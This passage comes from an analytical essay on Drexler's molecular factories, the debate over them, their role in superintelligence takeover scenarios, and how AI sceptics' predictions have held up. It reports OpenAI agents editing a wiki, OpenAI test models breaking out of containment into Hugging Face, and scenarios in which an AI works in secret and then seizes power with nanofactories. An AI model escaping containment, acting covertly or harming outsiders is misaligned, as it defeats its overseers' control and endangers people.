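LeCun, like Barnett and colleagues, expects developers to notice problems and correct them. With the wiki, this happened slowly and mostly out of public view. OpenAI learned of the problem weeks before the public did, and acknowledged it only after outside researchers documented the edits and Reuters reported them. The company said the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry has no standard for when to report such incidents.

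## Living cells as proof that molecular factories can be built

OpenAI's agents did harm through computers, and they depended on people to keep those computers running. In many stories about superintelligence, the machine escapes this dependence by building molecular factories, which need no workers and can make almost anything. The engineer Eric Drexler developed this idea in the 1980s, and his main evidence that such factories are possible was the living cell.

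### From ribosomes to assemblers

Every cell builds proteins with ribosomes, molecular machines about 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across. A ribosome moves along a strand of RNA copied from a gene and joins amino acids in the order the RNA specifies. Drexler compared the ribosome to a factory tool that cuts metal according to instructions on a punched tape.

In *Molecular engineering*, Drexler (1981) argued "by close analogies" instead of by mathematical proof, matching the parts of ordinary machines with parts of cells. For example, collagen fibres act as cables, enzymes hold molecules like clamps, and bacteria swim with a rotary motor. He reasoned that since cells contain struts, bearings, motors and controls, engineers could combine such parts into molecular robot arms.

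The plan had two stages. Engineers would first design new proteins, which bacteria would make and which would fold and join into machines by themselves. These machines would then build parts from tougher materials, such as diamond, by holding reactive molecules in position until they bonded. Engineers would use the parts to make what Drexler called assemblers, which could work in a vacuum or at extreme temperatures and build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers. Drexler expected all this within ten to fifty years when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986 (reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler 2006).

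At the time, biochemists could not predict how a chain of amino acids would fold, which seemed to rule out the first stage. Drexler answered that engineers, unlike scientists trying to understand natural proteins, can choose proteins that fold predictably. A protein of 1,000 amino acids has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would still have 10⁶⁰⁰ to choose from.

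He also considered the objection that organisms would already have assemblers if they were useful. He replied that evolution works by small changes and could not easily replace the ribosome, because the whole cell depends on it. Evolution never produced copper wires either, though they carry signals a million times faster than nerves. This is a good answer, but he concedes that no cell contains an assembler, so the cell is direct evidence only for the first stage.

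In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced free-floating assemblers with a desktop factory, in which tiny arms and conveyor belts would join small parts into larger ones. An arm that placed a million atoms a second, roughly the rate Drexler hoped for, would need 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 trillion arms. Nobody could make that many one at a time, so the scheme works only if the machines can make more machines.

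Molecular factories appeal to writers on superintelligence because a mind on a computer can't handle physical objects, but designing molecules is mostly mental work. In one scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, an AI works in secret until it has spread self-copying nanofactories around the world, and only then acts against people. Yudkowsky describes another scenario in the discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay by a computational physicist. In his scenario, a superintelligence works out how proteins fold, gets people to make some of its designs, and uses the results to build better machines in a few stages. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, since a superintelligence would presumably think of something better. Kurzweil needed the same technology to send tiny robots through the bloodstream to repair the body and record the state of the brain.

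### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's most prominent opponent was Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules. *Engines of Creation* had drawn Smalley into nanotechnology, but he came to think that assemblers were impossible. His Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* (2001) argued that a robot controlling every atom in a reaction would need many fingers, and that because fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where the reaction happens. He argued that the fingers would also be too sticky, because an atom could bond to a finger and stay there.

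Drexler replied in an open letter that no assembler he had proposed had such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without them. His machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours as the molecules react. Baum (2003), in *Nanotechnology*, introduced the exchange that followed.

Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but used it against Drexler. He argued that enzymes work in water and so cannot make anything unstable in water. Biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, or aluminium. In his view, assemblers that relied on enzymes could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology", and assemblers that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody had discovered.

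Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Chemists already make diamond and semiconductors from vapour, without water. Machines that brought molecules together in chosen positions would also prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose another target.

In his last letter, Smalley compared this to making a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. He agreed that a robot arm could cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one, and that the list of reactions that worked reliably would be "very, very short". He also wrongly took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a silent admission of defeat.

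Neither Smalley nor Drexler answered the other's best point. Smalley never showed that chemistry by positioning must fail, and he exaggerated enzymes' need for water, since Alexander Klibanov and colleagues had shown in the 1980s that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. Drexler did not list the reactions that would build an assembler, or explain how protein machines working in water would make the first machine that worked without water.

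Drexler's use of the cell also shifted during the argument. He cited enzymes to show that precise chemistry is possible without fingers, then described a factory without the water in which enzymes fold and do most of their work. Hesse would have asked whether the factory lacked something essential to how enzymes work. If it does, the success of enzymes is little evidence that the factory would work, and Drexler has to rely on calculations instead.

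In 2008 two of Drexler's followers, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, worked out 65 reaction sequences by which nine kinds of tool could build diamond and more of the same tools. This partly answered Smalley's complaint about the short list, though they showed it only in computer calculations.

### Jones's objection

The physicist Richard Jones also doubted Drexler's plan, but he thought Smalley's central argument was wrong. Smalley had claimed that a reaction must follow a path through a space with a dimension for every way its atoms can move, and that this space is far too large for a robot arm to search. In a blog post collected in Soft Machines' *If biology is so smart*, Jones replied that this reasoning would make ordinary chemistry impossible, because nobody guides molecules through this space in a flask either. The starting molecules sit in one energy valley and the products in another,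 and nearly every reaction takes the lowest pass between them. Holding one molecule still on a surface leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong.

Jones also cited an experiment with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which has a tip sharp enough to image and move single atoms. Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip to join two molecules of iodobenzene into biphenyl. However, they worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero and had to inject electrons as well as push the molecules together.

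His own objection, in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), was that Drexler had drawn the wrong lesson from cells. Everyday machines do not work when shrunk to the size of molecules, because different forces dominate there. One measure of this is the Reynolds number, which compares a moving object's inertia with the drag of the fluid around it:

Re = density × speed × length / viscosity

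The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, is around a million for a person swimming and about 0.00003 for a bacterium, so a bacterium that stops its motor coasts for less than the width of an atom. Small objects also jiggle because water molecules constantly bombard them (Brownian motion), and surfaces that touch tend to stick.

Cells use Brownian motion to bring proteins together and sticky patches to hold them when they fit. Flexible proteins do work by changing shape. A machine with rigid gears and close tolerances would have to resist the same motion and stickiness, and Jones expected its parts to wobble, drag or seize up.

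The argument is very effective against a tiny submarine in the bloodstream. It is weaker against a sealed factory with a vacuum inside, where there is no water to slow things down. But heat would still shake the factory's own parts. A part's position typically varies by

x = √(kT / s)

where kT is the thermal energy and s is the part's stiffness. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature, x is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Make the part a hundred times more flexible, and x grows to 0.2 nanometres, more than that whole distance. Drexler therefore had a good reason to want hard materials.

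A reader of *The hard limits of hard nanotech* replied that scanning probes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is true, but each tip is part of an instrument large enough to hold. If the shape and material stay the same, stiffness shrinks in proportion to length, so heat makes an arm a million times smaller shake about a thousand times as far. The probes therefore don't show that such tiny arms can achieve the same precision.

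Jones called Drexler's designs "the least likely to deliver results", though he did not think they broke any physical law. He also argued that evolution has come closest to the best possible designs at the molecular scale, because molecular problems were the first it had to solve. His argument is plausible for jobs that cells do, such as turning chemical energy into movement, but less so for jobs that no organism ever needed done, such as making a computer chip.

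### The National Research Council's assessment

The US Congress asked for an independent opinion. A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, gave one in National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006). The committee found that molecules can assemble themselves into materials and simple devices, and that manufacturers already use such processes. Complex products are harder, because simple self-assembly has no way to correct errors. If each part has a probability p of going wrong, the chance that a product with N parts is perfect is

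(1 − p)ᴺ

With one error per million parts, a device with 1,000 parts will be perfect 99.9 percent of the time, but one with ten million parts will be perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts.

Cells correct some of their errors, and Drexler used this as evidence that assemblers could do the same. If a machine makes one mistake in 100,000 steps, and a checker misses one mistake in a million, the final error rate is one in 10¹¹. Some cells copy DNA about that accurately. But the ribosome, Drexler's model for the assembler, gets roughly one amino acid wrong in every 1,000 to 10,000. Cells tolerate this because they make many copies of each protein and can destroy the bad ones. A factory might also discard faulty parts if it could detect them.

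On Drexler's larger proposal, the committee concluded that people could calculate the possible speed, accuracy and efficiency of such factories but could not yet predict them with confidence. It recommended funding experiments linked to theoretical models. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, announced this as a call for "experimentation toward molecular manufacturing", and Drexler welcomed the report as an informed judgment at last. The report was less favourable than these responses suggest. It endorsed neither Drexler's 1986 claim that assemblers "definitely are feasible" nor Smalley's "never".

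### What people have built since

Researchers have become much better at moving single atoms. IBM scientists spelled the company's name with 35 xenon atoms on a nickel crystal in 1989, and in 2004 an Australian project placed individual phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues used mechanical force to swap single atoms between a microscope's tip and a surface at room temperature. The "sticky fingers" problem, in which a tool can't release the atom it holds, can therefore be overcome in at least some cases. But these methods handle only a few atoms at a time, usually on flat, carefully prepared surfaces.

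Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration set out in the early 2000s to build Drexler's factory directly. It planned to mass-produce complex structures by 2023 and sell nanofactories by 2030. According to *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, every publication the project listed was theoretical or computational. The collaboration also had much less money than it wanted, so its failure is only modest evidence that the idea can't work.

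DNA has been easier to work with. Nadrian Seeman pioneered building with DNA, and designers can now choose sequences that fold into a planned shape in a test tube. According to Drexler, someone could already design and make a structure of a million atoms in a working day by 2006. In 2018 a group in Munich built a DNA arm 25 nanometres long and swung it with electric fields. It looks like one of Drexler's robot arms, but it assembled itself in water and is made of soft material.

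Chemists have also built machines from small synthetic molecules. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work that included a light-driven rotary motor. In 2013 David Leigh's group made a molecular ring that crudely imitates a ribosome by travelling along a thread and picking up three amino acids in order. The ring took hours to pick up each one, while a bacterial ribosome adds more than ten a second.

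Protein design has come furthest. In 2003 David Baker's laboratory made a protein with a shape not found in nature, 17 years before AlphaFold could predict the shapes of natural proteins well. Drexler had been right that engineers could design some proteins before scientists could predict the shapes of most natural ones. But design became far more reliable when researchers adapted neural networks trained to predict protein structures. One resulting program, RFdiffusion, generates new proteins much as image generators produce pictures. In 2025 Baker's group reported using it to help design enzymes that carry out a reaction in four steps.

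The group had also designed protein axles and rotors that fit together as planned. This is close to the mechanical engineering that Drexler imagined, except that Brownian motion turned the parts at random and no fuel drove them in one direction. According to Chemistry World's *Viewing a bacterial flagellar motor in atomic detail*, the rotary motor that Drexler admired in bacteria also looks finely engineered and spins several hundred times a second, but it assembles itself, and most of the cell's machines look nothing like it.

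So far, progress has mostly followed biology's route. The nearest thing to a medical nanorobot is probably the fatty particle that carries RNA into cells in some Covid vaccines. Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter* points out that the particle's designers borrowed their principles from cells. Drexler's supporters can fairly reply that protein design was always his first stage. Contrary Research's *The Prospects of Molecular Manufacturing* quotes him as saying in 2022 that people were still "building tools that will enable us to build tools". But the second stage depends on a protein machine that builds diamond parts, and nobody has made one yet.

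Some supporters blame politics for the delay, because the founders of the US nanotechnology programme kept Drexler's ideas out of it. Jones doubts this, because scientists can make their careers by proving a Nobel laureate wrong, and American officials could not stop anyone in China from trying.

### What the cell proves

The cell is a better existence proof than most in this debate because it shows that molecular machines can build other molecular machines. But it doesn't support every assumption in stories about molecular factories.

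| Claim | Does the cell prove it? |
|---|---|
| Molecular machines can build complex molecules from coded instructions | Yes |
| They can copy themselves from simple ingredients | Yes, a bacterium can do so in about 20 minutes |
| They can together make large objects | Yes, including trees and whales |
| Rigid machines can do precise chemistry in a vacuum | No |
| Molecular machines can make almost any stable material | No |
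| A clever designer could build such machines within weeks | No |

The last claim matters most in the superintelligence stories, but cells provide almost no evidence for it, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years or more to produce the first ones. AlphaFold is a partial test. Yudkowsky's superintelligence begins by solving protein folding, and in 2020 people largely managed to predict protein shapes without a superintelligence. The later stages have not followed. A superintelligence might complete them much faster than people can, so this doesn't refute the scenario, but protein folding was evidently not the only serious obstacle.

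Better designs would not remove the need for experiments, which take time however fast the designer thinks. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* notes that accurate simulations of even small systems can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. One reader replied that a patient AI could wait for months if nobody noticed it. That is reasonable, but waiting would give up the sudden strike that makes the stories alarming, and would give people more time to notice.

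Another reader thought the dispute about diamond hardly mattered, because engineered organisms could do enough harm without it. Living cells are much better evidence for this reply than for nanofactories, since organisms already copy themselves and affect human bodies. Others compared the reply to predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then predicting that it will hit a sandbank after an engineer says the boilers are sound. The ship could still sink, but the prediction has lost some of its support.

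How much ruling out nanofactories would lower a superintelligence's chance of gaining power depends on how many other routes it has. Suppose it has ten independent routes, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 89 percent, and ruling out nanofactories lowers it only to 87 percent. If there are only two routes, ruling out nanofactories lowers the chance from 36 to 20 percent. Yudkowsky's defenders assume there are many routes, roughly as in the first case, while his critics assume there are few.

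Engineered organisms would also do only part of what nanofactories do in these stories. They could hurt people, but they could not readily replace the workers an AI relies on for chips and electricity. Robots might replace those workers, but building enough robots in ordinary factories would take time, materials and a great deal of human help.

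## How the sceptics' own analogies have fared

Ceglowski's analogies with cats and emus were about power, but sceptics have also used analogies to predict how fast AI would improve and spread. By late 2026, several of these predictions were old enough to check.

### Dreyfus's tree

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), an early attack on AI research, for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It begins with four predictions that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

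Eight years later, a chess program that Simon had helped to write had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, but no program could reliably choose the right translation of a word from its context. An early anthology on AI still reported tangible progress, which it defined as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon.

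Dreyfus's tree analogy is a good objection to that definition, because a method can bring people closer to a goal without ever getting them there. But we know that climbing a tree won't get us to the moon only because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody knew the corresponding facts about AI, so Dreyfus needed a separate reason to think that its methods would fall short of the goal.

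Dreyfus took an example from chess. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility does about 30 times as much work for each further move it looks ahead. Human players consider fewer than 100 positions. Dreyfus argued that they first "zero in" on a promising part of the board without listing the alternatives, and only then "count out" the possibilities. He thought that digital computers could only count out, and that major progress on tasks that also require zeroing in would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only existing prototype. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, accepted that people might build an artificial mind from components sufficiently like those of a human being.

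Counting out possible moves proved enough to win at chess. The work grows exponentially with the number of moves searched ahead, but computer speed also grew exponentially. If speed doubles every two years, a thirtyfold increase takes about ten years, and methods for skipping hopeless moves can roughly halve that time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. This was thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it was achieved by the method that sceptics had compared to climbing towards the moon.

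Go has far more legal moves than chess, and counting out worked poorly there. AlphaGo used trained neural networks to pick out promising moves and judge positions, and a search to check the consequences. This is close to the two steps Dreyfus described, but AlphaGo ran on digital computers. Dreyfus correctly identified what the programs of the 1960s lacked, but he was wrong that digital computers could not supply it. Ordinary chips now also translate languages and read printed pages, two other tasks he had discussed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, which AI helped to find, would satisfy a very strict reading of Simon's prediction about a theorem, though 59 years after his deadline.

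These successes do not make Simon's forecast a good one. He had extrapolated from programs that searched using rules of thumb, and that research did not lead to modern translation systems or language models. Dreyfus had good evidence that Simon's methods would not achieve within ten years what Simon had promised, but very little evidence about methods nobody had developed yet.

### An AI's childhood

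In his Idle Words talk, Ceglowski used an "argument from childhood" to dispute the premise that an artificial mind would develop at the speed of electronics. Even the cleverest people are born helpless and need years of contact with the world before they can do much. Ceglowski accepted that an AI might develop somewhat faster, but argued that it would have to learn at a human pace, because events in the real world take seconds or longer and the first AI would have only humans to learn from. He added that more intelligent animals take longer to grow up, and concluded that people might have to look after an AI for decades.

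Language models have not needed decades of training. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 80,000 years to read that much. Meta finished in about three months because it split the work among as many as 16,000 chips. A model can learn from thousands of documents at once, all written before its training began, while a child experiences events one at a time. A company can also copy the trained model, so it has to train it only once.

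The comparison with animals fails for a similar reason. Large brains need a lot of food and take a long time to grow, during which young animals depend on their parents. None of this applies to a neural network. Developers have trained some more capable models for longer, but they could use more chips instead.

Ceglowski was right that a mind needs a lot of experience. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, and Llama 3.1 learned from about 100,000 times as much language. His argument also still applies to skills that nobody can learn from existing text or practise quickly on a computer. An AI may have to wait a year to find out whether a business plan works, as a person would. He was also right to doubt that we can use a chip's speed to predict how quickly a mind will develop. Chips perform billions of steps a second, yet training a model on them still takes months.

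He objected that a trained network has no part that can be tweaked repeatedly, "short of retraining on even more data". Companies have improved their models mainly through such retraining. Developers now also train models on the models' own successful attempts at problems, so the new data need not come from people.

His view that AI owed its success to data rather than better algorithms was reasonable in 2016 but a poor guide to the next ten years, when algorithms improved faster than Cotra had forecast.

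One of Ceglowski's comparisons has held up better. He pointed out that people can't even build a secure webcam, and that someone had taken tens of millions of dollars by exploiting a flaw in a program on Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software. He therefore doubted that anyone could give a self-improving AI safe values on the first try. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of failure he had in mind, since OpenAI had failed to contain its own models during a test. But this argument helps his opponents, because if people can't build complicated software without serious mistakes, they have more reason to worry about a very powerful AI, if one is possible.

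### Kelly's Swiss Army knife

In a 2017 essay published on The Technium, Kevin Kelly predicted that AI would remain a collection of specialists, with hundreds of new kinds of artificial mind but "none that will be general purpose". He argued that humans do not have general-purpose minds and that AIs will not either. He reasoned that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind built like a Swiss Army knife would do many jobs passably and none very well.

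ARC-AGI-3 is a useful check on this prediction because it tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar tasks. It consists of small game-like environments whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one. The difference shows that the software around a model matters a lot, but even the lower score came from a model that people also use to write programs and answer questions about law or cooking.

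Kelly's prediction therefore looks wrong for most practical purposes, although these models still have odd weaknesses. The Swiss Army knife comparison was misleading because each blade takes up space in the handle that another could use, whereas a neural network can use the same parts for different skills. A model that has learned to follow an argument in English can use that ability in many subjects. It can also run specialised programs, such as a chess engine. Kelly's point about trade-offs still applies to efficiency, since a chess program that fits on a phone can beat any human player with a tiny fraction of the computing that a large language model uses.

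Kelly also predicted that silicon minds would think in ways alien to us, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. He thought only "very human-like wet tissue" could produce very human-like thought. Because their developers trained them on human writing, language models can pass for people in short conversations, which he would probably not have expected. Their internal workings may still be quite alien. A model might be able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis but have trouble counting coffee mugs, and it is hard to imagine a person like that.

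Kelly also wrote that there was "zero evidence" that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, by which he meant doubling at regular intervals. In his view, only the resources put into AI were growing that way. He had asked Kurzweil for evidence, and Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability required an exponential increase in computation and complexity, so the levels would arrive at a steady rate.

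On some measures this is still a good description. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while the models' effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. But as with chess ratings, the same progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of success. In Epoch AI's formula, 14 extra points multiply those odds by e^(14α), where α is the test's slope. The odds therefore rise by a factor of about 3 for WeirdML and 19 for ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-3.

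METR answered Kelly more directly in 2025, when it measured how long software tasks take people and found that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is exponential growth by his definition, at least for one kind of work. He may have been right that nobody had such evidence in 2017, but he was wrong to expect so little change. The result does not show that intelligence in general doubles every seven months, and it cannot show how long the trend will last.

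Kelly's best argument was against what he called "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can cure cancer just by thinking about it, because experiments on living cells take days, months or years. He wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. That goes too far, since AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from experiments that other people had already done. But the most spectacular AI result of 2026, on the Riemann hypothesis, does not refute Kelly's argument about medicine, because a mathematical proof requires no laboratory.

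### AI as electricity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They present AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, that people can keep under control. They expect it to transform the economy over decades, and offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

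The sceptics' main historical example is the electrification of factories. Before electricity, a large steam engine drove all the machines in a building through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric one, kept everything else, and gained little. Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that it took 40 years to work out what to do instead. Electric power could go wherever a machine needed it, so owners could arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers.

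Narayanan divides the spread of AI into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, early users learn to work with the products, and finally whole organisations change. He thinks the last stage takes decades and had not really started by July 2026, even in software engineering. If he is right, better models can arrive every few months without transforming the economy nearly as fast.

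ARC-AGI-3 and the Riemann hypothesis do not test this forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor never said that AI's abilities would stop improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. A better test is whether people use AI and what they get out of it.

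Surveys from 2026 fit their view fairly well. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, though over 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. In November, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring.

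Still, ChatGPT was released only four years ago, which is too recent to test a forecast about decades. American cities got their first electric power stations in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied about 5 percent of factory power in 1900 and about half in 1920. Businesses seem to have started using AI sooner than factories started using electric motors, although using a chatbot is much easier than rewiring a factory.

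AI could also spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to wait for power lines and replace expensive machinery, whereas most offices already have the computers and internet connections that AI needs. AI can also write the software that connects it to a company's records, while electricity could not help anyone redesign a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the hardest obstacles are laws, habits and institutions. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. This is a good answer for hospitals and courts, but a weaker one for new companies that can organise themselves around AI from the start.

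*AI is not normal technology* (2026) accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. Electricity is a poor guide to recursive self-improvement in particular, because electric motors could not be used to design better motors. An intelligence explosion would also begin inside a few AI companies that already use AI for most of their programming, so slow adoption elsewhere would not prevent it.

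Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if developers achieve recursive self-improvement. They doubt that it would lead to superintelligence, because a better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system. They also thought recursive self-improvement was a long way off. An August 2026 essay that they list in *At a glance* describes two case studies, which gave early evidence that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Three months later, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. The two findings are compatible, since agents can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it.

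The break-in at Hugging Face already counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's framework. They wrote that AI produces benefits and risks when people deploy it, not when developers build it, which gives society many chances to step in. But OpenAI was still testing the models that broke in. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better containment would have prevented this, and they do think that controlling AI is feasible. Even so, a model can evidently harm outsiders before any customer has decided to use it.

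They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They reasoned that forecasting is unlike chess, because much of the future is unpredictable and extra computing soon stops helping.

In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP. But in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports that a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in spring 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore holds for now, but one would expect a tie either if both teams were near the limit of what anyone can foresee or if AI were about to move ahead.

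The two sides now describe the same year very differently. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting that people should expect rapid change. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) says we are evidently in the early stages of the singularity, because AI has begun to work at the frontier of science. In Mounk's 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said the transformation would still take decades. Much of their evidence is compatible, because Clark is talking mainly about what AI can do and Narayanan about how the economy changes.

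### Uncertainty and early arrival

Kelly ended his essay by admitting that he could be wrong, since people know so little about intelligence. He thought a singularity was possible but very unlikely, and compared it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but should not govern our plans for cities or the climate. Astronomers can estimate asteroid risk by counting craters and tracking objects that pass near the Earth. Kelly had no similar data for superintelligence, so his comparison depends on assuming that the probability is low, which is the point in dispute.

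Knowing little about minds is a reason to consider a wider range of dates for human-level AI, including earlier ones. Suppose two people both expect it in 2050, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 5 years, the first should put the chance of it arriving before 2030 at about 1 in 30,000. With a standard deviation of 20 years, the second should put it at about 16 percent, so he has far more reason to prepare for AI in the 2020s even though he is much less certain about the date.
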